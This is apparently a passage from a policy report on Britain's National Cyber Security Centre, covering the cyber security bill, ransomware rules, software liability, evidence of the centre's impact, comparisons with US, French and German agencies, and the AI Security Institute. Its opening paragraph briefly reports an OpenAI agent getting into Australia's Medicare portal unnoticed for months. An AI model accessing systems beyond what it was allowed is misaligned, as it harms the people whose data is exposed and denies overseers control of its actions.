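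Cabinet Office plans from a week earlier included reports of near misses, where an AI system almost caused harm. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that reporting rules would achieve little unless companies could see what their AI agents were doing. She cited an OpenAI agent getting into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

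Peers on the National Resilience Committee had the opposite worry about the bill as a whole. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that they called its scope "limited" and wanted regulators to have enough staff and money to enforce it. The bill excludes most of the public sector, as well as Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover, which were both attacked in 2025, although it may cover IT contractors that such companies use.

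### Reporting a ransom demand

The Home Office has separate plans for ransomware that would apply to many of the companies the bill leaves out. In January 2025 it proposed to ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. Any other victim wanting to pay would have to tell the government first, and officials could stop a payment that would break sanctions or fund terrorism. The Home Office also suggested that victims report an attack within 72 hours, whether or not they meant to pay, and send a fuller account within 28 days.

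In July 2025 the government said that nearly three-quarters of respondents supported the ban and that it would develop all three measures. The cyber bill as introduced contained none of them. The Home Office wanted victims to report each attack only once. That would be an improvement, because a water company whose customer records had been encrypted might otherwise have to report the same attack to its water regulator, the data protection regulator and the Home Office.

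The payment rules could make some victims slower to ask the NCSC for help. A manufacturer with no working backups may want the centre's help to rebuild its network while it quietly negotiates with the gang. If it feared that the NCSC would tell the officials who could block the payment, it might not contact the NCSC until it had paid. A clear rule on what the NCSC tells those officials would matter more to this company than the memorandum with the data protection regulator.

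### Should the software maker pay?

Neither set of plans puts much pressure on the companies that write faulty software. William Hague, in his foreword to Hannigan's 2019 paper, had already named regulating product design as one of the main challenges ahead. Alexander Martin reported that Richard Horne returned to the issue in November 2026, saying that for decades organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap". Horne was criticising both the buyers who keep old systems running and the market that lets them.

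In its October 2026 budget, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question, and credits years of pressure from the NCSC, especially from Ollie Whitehouse. But the pledge was one bullet point in a 166-page document, and the government has not said which department will lead the consultation or whether it wants fines, compensation claims or both.

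The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is consulting on whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should treat software and AI systems as products. That change could help a patient injured by faulty software, but it would do little for Jaguar Land Rover because the Act doesn't currently cover damage to business property or lost trade.

Any such law would need a standard for what a careful developer does. American proposals stalled for years over how to define one. Britain could start from the voluntary code of practice for software security, which the NCSC helped to write and the Commons Business and Trade Committee wants to make binding. The European Union has gone further. From December 2027 its regulators will be able to fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle,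 has argued that liability would stifle innovation. A badly drafted rule could punish volunteers who give code away, or make companies reluctant to admit flaws. Without a rule, though, suppliers can sell faulty software and leave their customers to pay for the resulting break-ins.

### Is the NCSC still an outsider?

A compulsory report does not break a confidence, because the company must also send it to the regulator. The NCSC would not punish a company for sending it late. For a first notice, the bill should therefore have little effect on how far a company can trust the NCSC, and it would give the NCSC a much better view of attacks than voluntary reports do.

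The conversation that follows a report is more likely to suffer. To remove an intruder, the NCSC may need to know that an engineer warned the board about the weakness a year ago, or that nobody had checked the backups. A company has more reason to let its lawyers answer if its regulator has known about the attack since the first day and can fine it 4% of its turnover. Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and what it means* says that the reports should give both regulators and the NCSC a clearer picture of threats, but a company worried about a penalty may report only what the law requires.

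Australia dealt with this problem in 2024 by passing a law that limits how its cyber agency, which is also part of a signals intelligence organisation, can use and share what a victim tells it voluntarily. The law also generally stops regulators from using that information against the victim. The company must still meet its other reporting duties, and a regulator can still find the same facts through its own investigation. British companies currently have to rely on the NCSC's policy and its record of keeping secrets. Britain could copy the Australian protection for everything a company tells the NCSC beyond its compulsory report.

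## Is there evidence that the NCSC has made the UK safer?

The NCSC's incident totals will probably rise once companies have to report intruders who have not yet caused any damage, but Britain could be safer despite the higher totals. In a hypothetical example, most companies have poor monitoring in the first year, and the NCSC hears about one serious break-in in five. Two years later, companies are better at spotting intruders, so they report more of them and remove them sooner.

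| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious break-ins | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share the NCSC hears about | 20% | 50% |
| Incidents in the NCSC's count | 200 | 400 |
| Average loss | £500,000 | £300,000 |
| Total loss | £500 million | £240 million |

The number of recorded incidents can double while losses fall by more than half. It can also fall while losses rise, if victims stop noticing or reporting attacks. Because the NCSC also decides what to count, the recent fall in nationally significant incidents is weak evidence that the UK has become safer.

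Researchers can't compare the UK with an identical country without an NCSC, and many similar countries were strengthening their own cyber agencies in the same years. Comparing the UK before and after 2016 doesn't help much either, because ransomware gangs became far more capable over that period. Losses could have risen every year and still been lower than they would have been without the centre.

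The NCSC never hears about most attacks. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack had reported the most disruptive one outside the organisation. The previous year's survey implied that tens of thousands of businesses had faced a ransomware attack, though many of the attempts probably failed. *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* (2024) says the NCSC's incident team handled 20 ransomware cases in the year to August 2024.

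The same announcement contains some of the most direct evidence of harm prevented. The team sent 542 warnings to particular organisations that year, up from 258, and almost half concerned signs that criminals were preparing a ransomware attack. An organisation that finds the intruder at that stage can act before it loses access to its files. The NCSC doesn't say how many recipients acted in time, or how many of the intruders would have gone on to attack. If one in ten of those early warnings prevented an attack, they prevented more ransomware attacks than the team handled.

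### What businesses say

The polling company Ipsos carries out the Cyber Security Breaches Survey for the government. It asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have identified a breach or attack in the past 12 months. Their answers don't depend on the NCSC's records, so the survey is the best regular check on the centre's own account.

In 2018, 43% of businesses reported a cyber breach or attack. The figure fell to 32% in 2019, rose to 46% in 2020, was back at 32% in 2023 and reached 50% in 2024. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), it then fell to 43%, or about 612,000 businesses, and it was unchanged in the latest survey. Attacks on British business are unlikely to have fallen by a quarter in 2019 and recovered a year later, so much of the movement probably comes from changes in what firms noticed and thought worth reporting.

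The headline figure also combines very different events. In the latest survey, 51% of businesses that reported any breach or attack had experienced only phishing, which may mean only that someone received a fraudulent email. The share of businesses that suffered a cyber crime other than phishing is more informative, and it has stayed at 3% or 4% for three years. DSIT changed the crime questions before then, so there is no comparable figure from the NCSC's early years.

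The ransomware figures look more encouraging, with the share of businesses reporting an attack falling from 3% to 1% in a year. But a survey like this can easily miss the most damaging attacks. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and only one in 20 put it above £4,000. The year's worst attack, on Jaguar Land Rover, cost the country an estimated £1.9 billion.

The questions about habits come closer to what the NCSC tries to influence. Among the smallest businesses, the share requiring two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) rose from 35% to 43% in a year. But among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the share assessing their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber attacks fell from 53% to 44%. This looks rather like the plateau Hannigan described in 2015, with small gains that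 firms don't always keep.

Few businesses seem to get their advice directly from the NCSC. Only 1% named it as a source, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT supplier. Some of those consultants may be passing on its guidance, so the 1% may understate the NCSC's reach. When interviewers read out the title of the "10 Steps" guidance, 17% of businesses recognised it, up from about one in eight in 2024.

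### The auditors' verdicts

The National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) examines the £1.3 billion programme that supported the national strategy. The report concludes that the government had "successfully established" the NCSC, but this doesn't show that attacks did less harm. It singles out Active Cyber Defence as an area where officials had evidence of impact, though the NCSC was still working out how to compare the results with the size of the problem.

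The Cabinet Office had 326 measures of progress but was not yet using 107 of them, because it distrusted the evidence or planned to use them later. It had high confidence that Britain would meet one of the strategy's 12 goals by 2021, which was managing incidents. The NCSC leads that work, so this counts in its favour, although the judgement came from the department running the programme. Officials had low confidence in their evidence for six other goals, and the auditors couldn't say how those goals were progressing, for national security reasons.

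The Cabinet Office had never written a business case for the whole National Cyber Security Programme. In the programme's first two years, the government lent or moved £169 million, 37% of planned spending, to counter-terrorism and other security work. Meg Hillier, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, said ministers had launched the programme "without getting the basics right", according to WiredGov's *Serious weaknesses in set-up of National Cyber Security Programme* (2019). The poor starting measurements still matter because nobody can now collect better ones for 2016.

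The second audit, the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), has better data because independent reviewers had begun assessing departments. Until 2023 the Cabinet Office relied on departments' self-assessments and estimated from them that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards. It then introduced GovAssure, in which the reviewers check departments against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework.

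In the first year, 35 departments and other central bodies assessed 72 systems that they considered critical to their most important services. Reviewers examined 58 of these systems and found serious gaps in basic controls, such as keeping track of equipment, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high".

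This was a first measurement, so it can't show whether departments were getting better or worse. GovAssure also didn't cover legacy systems, because many of its recommended controls wouldn't apply to them. These are outdated systems that departments still use, often without supplier support, and they are among the systems most likely to be weak. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. They rated 63 of these as high risk and had no fully funded plan for dealing with 120.

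By January 2025 the number of known legacy systems had risen to 319, SC Magazine UK reports. Some of the added systems may have only recently become outdated, but departments had probably also looked harder for them, like the companies in the invented example.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) followed in May. The MPs concluded that departments had underestimated the threat, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. They also expected the government to miss its target for the end of that year (Computer Weekly's *Government will miss cyber resiliency targets, MPs warn* (2025)) and called for "a fundamentally different approach" (quoted in The Stack). They questioned senior officials but drew heavily on the audit, so their report isn't a separate measurement.

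*Are we ready?*, a November 2026 report by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, looks beyond government. It calls the UK underprepared and says the public doesn't have a full picture of how often Russia, China and Iran attack the country. That lack of information also makes it hard for outsiders to check how far the committee is right.

### Top marks for organisation

International rankings are much more favourable. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. Britain came 12th in the 2017 edition, first in the next one and joint second in the 2020 edition. In 2024 the agency replaced the ranking with tiers and put Britain in the top tier, along with 45 other countries.

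The index scores each country on its laws, technical bodies, national organisation, training and international cooperation. Governments fill in a questionnaire and supply evidence, which the agency checks. A country can therefore earn points for having a national incident team even if the team is ineffective. Setting up the NCSC was the kind of step that earns points, so Britain's high score isn't separate evidence that the centre works. The index is more useful to a government that has no cyber law or incident team and wants to know what it lacks.

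### Good advice and weak incentives

The main criticism of the British approach is that companies often have good commercial reasons to ignore the NCSC. Hannigan wrote in 2019 that the country had been "too slow to use regulatory levers and too reliant on exhortation". He gave the example of a cheap security camera that criminals take over. The camera probably still works, so its owner has little reason to pay more for a safer one, and the manufacturer has little reason to make one.

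A company's own network can present the same problem. Suppose a food distributor could replace an old system for £1 million a year, cutting the yearly chance of a shutdown from 3% to 1%. A shutdown would cost the distributor £30 million and its suppliers and customers another £70 million. Replacing the system would reduce the country's expected losses by £2 million a year, but the distributor's by only £600,000. The distributor's board could therefore understand the NCSC's advice and still reject it, because following it would lose the company money.

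The survey suggests that many boards have taken such risks at little cost, since the typical worst breach costs nothing. In 2025 Whitehouse blamed insecure products on weak incentives, and Horne's remark about "tech on the cheap" in November 2026 was aimed partly at companies that delay upgrades. Alexander Martin reported that Horne also warned executives they would have to explain themselves to investors and customers "when food isn't on shelves". Having to explain itself might still cost the distributor less than compensating everyone else for their £70 million in losses.

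In October 2025 ministers wrote to the heads of Britain's largest listed companies, urging them to improve their cyber defences. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) argued that unless regulation, incentives and enforcement backed such appeals, many companies would keep treating security as a cost.

Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, thought the NCSC was "doing what it can within its limited mandate". Jarnecki (2025) doubted that the national strategy was working fast enough, and cited a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents, from about a dozen to 18. Those are too few incidents to show a trend, though his point about the mandate doesn't depend on them.

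There is less evidence that tougher rules would make companies safer. Hannigan says New York's detailed 2017 regulations significantly affected what financial firms spent money on, but he gives no figures, and a change in spending doesn't show that the firms became harder to attack. Britain has since moved towards the rules he wanted for cameras. Since April 2024, the law has banned manufacturers from selling connected consumer devices with a default password that is easy to guess or the same on every device.

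The argument about commercial incentives fits government departments poorly, because they have no shareholders. Ministers gave them £1.3 billion for cyber security and old technology in 2021, but some departments still cut their security work to pay for other things. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security jobs in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, a shortage that a regulator can't solve by ordering organisations to fix their networks.

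### Who is to blame for what?

The NCSC's defenders can reply that ministers never gave it the power to change any of this. It can't set a department's budget, fine a distributor or hold a software company liable for its mistakes. Horne admitted in 2024 that organisations needed to put the centre's advice into practice "much more across the board", but he could only ask them again to do so.

The reply is fair, though the centre's founders had not wanted some of those powers. The NCSC also helped shape the rules that regulators apply, and Hannigan later said its outcome-based approach could leave practitioners with too little detail.

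| Failure | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| Few small firms use the NCSC's advice directly | The NCSC, and the departments that promote its schemes |
| The NCSC's services lack comparison groups, and its incident totals are hard to compare | The NCSC |
| Officials underestimated criminal gangs | The NCSC and GCHQ, though the police led on cyber crime |
| The 2016 programme began without good baselines | The Cabinet Office |
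| Government still runs old, poorly protected systems | The departments that own them, and the ministers who set their budgets |
| New cyber law took years, and software makers still face little liability | Ministers |
| Essential services put off improvements the law already requires | The companies, and the regulators that let them |
| Organisations leave available updates uninstalled | The organisations, and suppliers whose products are hard to update |

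It is harder to say who is responsible for some departments' continuing confusion about which body does what. Ministers created the NCSC partly because of that confusion. More than eight years after first reporting it, the National Audit Office found that some departments still didn't know how far the NCSC or the Cabinet Office's security group was responsible for protecting government and managing incidents. The two bodies could explain their responsibilities to departments without new powers.

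## How do the United States, France and Germany place their cyber agencies?

Several countries similar to Britain keep their cyber agencies outside their intelligence agencies. The US agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, the French agency is part of a secretariat under the prime minister, and the German agency is under the interior ministry. Unlike the NCSC, all three can give binding orders to some organisations.

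| | NCSC (UK, 2016) | CISA (US, 2018) | ANSSI (France, 2009) | BSI (Germany, 1991) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | GCHQ | Department of Homeland Security | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | Interior ministry |
| Legal basis | GCHQ's functions under a 1994 Act | Its own Act of Congress, and laws on federal networks | A decree, with powers in the Defence Code | The BSI Act, rewritten in 2025 |
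| Access to intelligence | Direct, as part of GCHQ | Through the NSA, FBI and others | Through the intelligence services, plus its own sensors | Through a joint centre with police and intelligence |
| Power to compel | None in general | Federal civilian agencies | Operators of vital services | About 29,500 organisations |
| Role in incidents | Advises victims, coordinates the response | Helps victims recover, while the FBI investigates | Advises victims and sends teams to the worst cases | Advises victims and sends teams to the worst cases |
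| Staff | More than 1,000 | About 2,200 (August 2026) | Just over 600 (2024) | About 1,700 (2024) |
| Distance from ministers | Chief reports to GCHQ's director | President chooses the director and can dismiss them | Director reports to the prime minister's secretary-general | President of the BSI answers to the interior ministry |

Germany has the largest agency relative to its population, with about 20 staff per million people. The NCSC has roughly 15, ANSSI nine and CISA six. These comparisons are rough, because CISA also advises on physical dangers such as bombs, and the NCSC relies on GCHQ colleagues who don't appear in its total.

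### Orders for departments, advice for companies

The United States deliberately kept the NSA away from most civilian networks. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a part in protecting sensitive information on civilian computers. Many in Congress disliked having a secret military agency do this, and in 1987 Congress passed a law making the institute now called NIST responsible for setting most civilian standards. The dispute resurfaced in 2009, when Rod Beckstrom resigned as head of a small coordinating office in Homeland Security, also called the National Cyber Security Center. He complained that the NSA dominated the work and said no single organisation should control all the government's network security.

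Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018, mostly by reorganising an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA still protects military and intelligence systems and has had its own cyber security directorate since 2019. The United States therefore has a civilian agency in CISA and, in the NSA, a body rather like the secret half of the NCSC.

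A 2014 law lets the Department of Homeland Security give binding directives to federal civilian agencies, and CISA now issues them. When the SolarWinds break-in became public in December 2020, CISA ordered those agencies to disconnect the affected Orion software or switch it off, and to report back by noon the next day. The NCSC could only tell British users what to check. In November 2021 CISA began a public list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix new ones. Companies don't have to follow the list, but their security managers can use it to decide which updates to install first.

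The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, judged the directives effective. Under a 2015 order, agencies dealt with about 2,500 of 3,600 serious flaws within 30 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Finds DHS Directives Effective in Helping Federal Agencies Address Cyber Risks*. CISA can't fine a department for being late. GAO has been less satisfied with CISA's programme for monitoring departments' networks. It asked CISA for better guidance on protecting networks and data, and that recommendation was still open in May 2026.

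CISA's work with industry is mostly voluntary, like the NCSC's. It can require an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable device so that it can warn them, but it can't make the owner fix the device. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A 2022 law will require infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline to finish the detailed rule, which has been with the White House since 1 October 2026.

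Even voluntary sharing depends on Congress. A 2015 law protects companies from some legal risks when they share threat information. Congress let it lapse in autumn 2025, then revived it temporarily. Three dozen business groups want Congress to renew it for ten years before it expires again in December 2026, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

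### How CISA lost a third of its staff

Donald Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 for saying publicly that the presidential election had been secure. Republicans also accused the agency of suppressing conservative opinions, because it had worked with technology companies to address false claims about elections. After returning to office, Trump signed a memorandum in April 2025 that portrayed Krebs as a threat to national security. The next day, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people. When more layoffs came that October, a Homeland Security spokesperson said CISA had been "focused on censorship, branding and electioneering", according to *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (Axios, 2025).

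CISA had about 3,300 staff in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk. By August 2026 it had about 2,200 and planned to hire 330 more (Nextgov/FCW, *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts*, 2026). In September, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). Even if all 250 join, CISA will have about a quarter fewer staff than in January 2025.

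The White House wants further cuts in 2027. Its budget would abolish 867 positions at CISA, 301 of them vacant, leaving 2,865 authorised positions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that figure as the number of employees, but the agency already has far fewer. CISA also expects to do up to 240 fewer penetration tests, a fall of about 60%, and would lose 71 of the field advisers who help towns and utilities. Congress has not yet agreed to these cuts. It reduced the previous year's proposed cut from $495 million to around $300 million (McKay's *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026)) and told CISA to keep as many staff as Congress had funded (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026)).

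In August 2026 CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free assessment, which it called redundant. James Lewis, a former official who helped shape American cyber policy, told McKay that the agency no longer functioned. He described local water companies with a dozen employees, one of whom looks after cyber security in his spare time. A company that small probably can't pay to replace a free assessment, as a large bank can.

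The number of attacks that have succeeded because of the cuts is much harder to determine. The Democrats who asked GAO to investigate admit in their letter that "little is known" about the cuts' effect on CISA's services (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026).

CISA hasn't had a Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026, and an earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew after months of waiting. At a hearing on 19 November, Trump's new nominee, Michael LoSapio of the data company Palantir, promised to find out where the cuts had left gaps (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also said he did not believe there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to delay his confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis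 plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

Placing CISA inside the NSA might not have protected it from political pressure, since Trump also dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. CISA's election work probably exposed it to that pressure more than its position outside the NSA did. Britain gave the job of watching for false claims online to a policy department, so the NCSC could protect election computers without judging what people said about the result. CISA has since become more cautious, and stayed largely in the background before the November 2026 elections while offering free scans for weaknesses, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026).

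### France keeps its defenders apart from its spies

France's cyber agency, ANSSI, belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, a small office that coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The government created ANSSI by decree in July 2009 from a directorate already within the secretariat. ANSSI does not collect foreign intelligence or attack other countries' systems. In its 2018 review of cyber defence, the secretariat contrasted this with Britain and America, where intelligence agencies hold much of the skill in both attack and defence. It argued that companies and the public would more readily accept the state's help from an agency that didn't spy.

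ANSSI also has powers that the NCSC's founders refused. A 2013 law covers more than 200 "operators of vital importance", including power, transport and water companies. Their names are secret. The prime minister sets security rules for their most important systems, on ANSSI's advice. Operators have to report incidents and let ANSSI or an approved company inspect them. A manager who ignores the rules can be fined €150,000, and the company €750,000. If the imaginary British water company were a vital operator in France, a rule could require it to follow ANSSI's advice to separate its networks.

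The British founders feared that victims would stop reporting attacks to a body with such powers. ANSSI's experience suggests the danger is smaller than they thought, though nobody knows how many French companies don't report attacks. When hackers took the broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in April 2015, ANSSI sent specialists to help investigate and rebuild. Two years later they described the attack in detail at a public conference. French fines are also small for a large energy company, so its lawyers may have less to fear from them than from the turnover-based fines in Britain's cyber security bill.

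ANSSI isn't completely separate from intelligence. It meets the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the military cyber command and the foreign ministry in a joint group that handles cyber crises. It also gathers its own information from sensors it runs on government networks. Since 2018 it has been able to place detection equipment at telecoms and hosting companies when it knows of a threat to public bodies or vital operators.

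Suppose the French foreign intelligence service learns that a hacking group has rented a server near Paris to attack a power company. It can tell ANSSI, which can then collect technical data from the server and look for other victims. The telecoms regulator oversees this. In 2023 the French Parliament also required software makers to tell ANSSI and their French customers about serious flaws. It let ANSSI order companies to block or redirect web addresses that attackers use, whereas Britain's blocking service, Share and Defend, is voluntary.

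France has therefore replaced some of what the NCSC gets from GCHQ with legal powers. Those powers are set out in published law, but the intelligence service still decides what to pass on to ANSSI. France has not published a procedure like GCHQ's equities process, so outsiders can't tell how often ANSSI gets to argue for disclosing a flaw that the service wants to keep secret.

The French agency will soon have to deal with many more organisations under the European Union's NIS2 directive, which replaced the rules behind Britain's NIS Regulations. In March 2025 the French Senate passed a bill to apply the directive to about 15,000 organisations. The agency's staff of some 600 can know 200 operators well, but they will have to handle most of the 15,000 through standard forms and outside auditors.

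### Germany moved its experts out

Germany moved its security experts out of its intelligence agency, an option British ministers hardly seem to have considered in 2015. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, and became a separate civilian body under the interior ministry in January 1991. Its first president, Otto Leiberich, had run the cipher office.

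This settled the conflict between protecting networks and spying abroad, but created a similar one at home. The interior ministry also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which sometimes want to break into suspects' phones and computers. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published documents showing that the BSI had helped the police with their surveillance software while publicly denying it. A security researcher who had found a flaw in a phone might reasonably have hesitated to report it to the BSI.

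A 2021 law required the BSI to base its work for ministries on scientific and technical knowledge. That year's new coalition government promised to make the BSI more independent, but it is still part of the ministry, which can give it instructions.

Its warning against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, shows why that matters. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, so there was a real risk that Moscow would force the company to misuse it. German courts upheld the warning. But the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine *Der Spiegel* used freedom of information law to obtain internal papers, which showed that officials had discussed the warning with the interior ministry first and that political considerations had influenced it. They couldn't have used the equivalent British law to get the NCSC's papers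 on Huawei.

In October 2022 a satirical television programme questioned BSI president Arne Schönbohm's links to an association he had helped to found. One member company, Protelion, belonged to a Russian group whose founder had worked for the KGB. The interior minister, Nancy Faeser, barred Schönbohm from his duties 11 days after the broadcast. The ministry found no grounds for disciplinary action and moved him to run the government's training academy. A Munich court later stopped the broadcaster from repeating some of its claims. Claudia Plattner replaced Schönbohm in July 2023.

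Faeser said the public had lost confidence in him, a serious problem for someone whose job is to give trusted advice. But she removed him before her officials had established whether he had done anything wrong. A technical adviser who can lose the job that quickly has a reason to avoid embarrassing the minister.

Meanwhile the BSI has become much more powerful. Germany's law implementing NIS2 took effect on 6 December 2025 and raised the number of organisations the BSI supervises from about 4,500 to 29,500. These organisations must register, manage their risks, and report serious incidents within 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72. The BSI can demand evidence, inspect companies and order them to fix problems. Fines can reach €10 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover for big companies.

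The BSI therefore combines the NCSC's advisory work with much of the regulatory work that Britain divides among a dozen bodies. A German manufacturer deals with one agency, but that agency can't easily be expert in both chlorine pumps and hospital scanners. The government's own computers also still have security problems, despite the BSI's strong powers over companies. According to a 2025 report in *Der Spiegel*, federal auditors found that fewer than a tenth of more than 100 government data centres met minimum standards for a crisis.

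### Does the British choice travel?

Canada, Australia and New Zealand all have their cyber centres inside signals intelligence agencies. Ciaran Martin's biography at the Blavatnik School of Government says countries "like Canada and Australia" adopted the NCSC model. The dates are consistent with this, but Martin has an interest in the claim, and New Zealand put a centre in its signals intelligence agency five years before the NCSC opened.

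Canada followed Britain most closely. In October 2018 it merged the security staff of its signals intelligence agency with teams from two civilian departments. It then gave the agency a clearer law than GCHQ has. If a power company asks in writing for help on its own network, the defence minister must authorise any work that could otherwise break the law, and a retired judge must approve the authorisation.

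Australia tried both designs. Its cyber security centre opened in 2014 as an office shared by several agencies, the arrangement that Hannigan says many Whitehall departments preferred. The office was inside the domestic intelligence service's headquarters, which made it hard for company engineers to visit. In 2018 the government moved the centre into the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and gave it a more accessible building.

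Not all companies cooperated. In June 2021 the directorate's head, Rachel Noble, told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company that her staff had tried to help after reading in the press that it had been attacked. The company brought in its lawyers and shared little. Two weeks later its network was still down, and within three months attackers were back. Parliament has since protected the information that victims volunteer and allowed ministers to authorise the directorate to intervene in a critical company's network as a last resort.

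New Zealand has gone further in mixing intelligence with regulation. Since 2013 telecoms companies have had to tell its signals intelligence agency about planned changes to their networks. The agency used these rules in 2018 to stop the operator Spark from using Huawei equipment for 5G. From 2017 a separate response team in the business ministry served small firms and the public. The government moved that team into the intelligence agency in 2023, mainly to end confusion over whom to call.

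These countries are weak evidence that the model would work elsewhere. They belong to the Five Eyes alliance with Britain and the United States, whose intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the 1940s and 1950s. Each already had a large signals agency that employed security experts. A country whose best specialists work in a telecoms regulator would gain much less from copying them, and one whose spies answer to a ruling party might frighten companies away.

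Sweden and Denmark are better tests because neither belongs to the Five Eyes alliance. They are neighbouring democracies with similar enemies, but in 2024 they moved their cyber centres in opposite directions. Four agencies originally ran Sweden's centre together. Ministers decided this was too weak, and in November 2024 they put the centre inside the country's signals intelligence agency. Denmark had kept its centre in military intelligence since 2012, but in 2024 it began moving much of the work to a new civilian ministry for emergencies.

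### Placement, money and law

The most useful comparative study is Sergei Boeke's *National Cyber Crisis Management* (2018), which examined the Netherlands, Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic. It concluded that putting the national response team inside or outside the intelligence community shapes how information flows and who does what in a crisis, but it did not try to measure whether one arrangement led to fewer successful attacks. *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015), by Robert Morgus, Isabel Skierka, Mirko Hohmann and Tim Maurer, argued that national response teams should stay outside intelligence agencies and police forces so that others would trust them. The argument is plausible, but it is also based on how such teams work rather than on a comparison of the damage countries suffered.

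The available figures don't show which of the four countries has the most secure networks. ANSSI counted 1,361 incidents in 2024, while the NCSC gave direct support in 430 in the year to August 2024. France and Britain have almost the same population, but the two counts aren't comparable, because ANSSI counts cases where it has confirmed that an attacker did something on a victim's system, whether or not the victim needed much help. The International Telecommunication Union's index put all four countries in its top tier.

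Changes within each country are more revealing. CISA has been in the same department since it opened, but lost a third of its staff in under two years. ANSSI stayed under the prime minister while Parliament repeatedly expanded its powers, and the number of organisations the BSI supervises grew more than sixfold without a change of ministry. If these agencies' services got better or worse over those periods, the cause can't be their placement and must mostly be money, law and the ability to keep good staff.

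Placement can still affect an agency's recruitment, legal powers and access to secret intelligence. A specialist who wants to work on the most advanced foreign attacks may prefer GCHQ to a civil service department, while one who wants to publish may choose ANSSI. Legislators may also be readier to give inspection powers to an agency that doesn't spy, although New Zealand's gave them to one that does. The clearest direct effect is on access to intelligence, because an NCSC analyst can ask a GCHQ colleague about a hacking group, while an analyst at Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI has to ask another agency.

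Sweden and Denmark could help measure these effects by publishing how many companies reported attacks and how quickly warnings went out, before and after 2024. Researchers could then at least see whether either move changed what people told the government.

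## What can AI security institutes take from the NCSC?

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It tests the most capable AI models, often before their developers release them. Unlike the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, AISI is part of an ordinary civil service department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither body can make a company act on its expert judgement.

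The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the new body would not be a regulator and would not declare any system safe. The minister for AI told Parliament in October that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Its directors are Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who advised then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in the July 2026 reorganisation, but its website still listed it under its old department on 30 November, when it posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

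### A narrower remit

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

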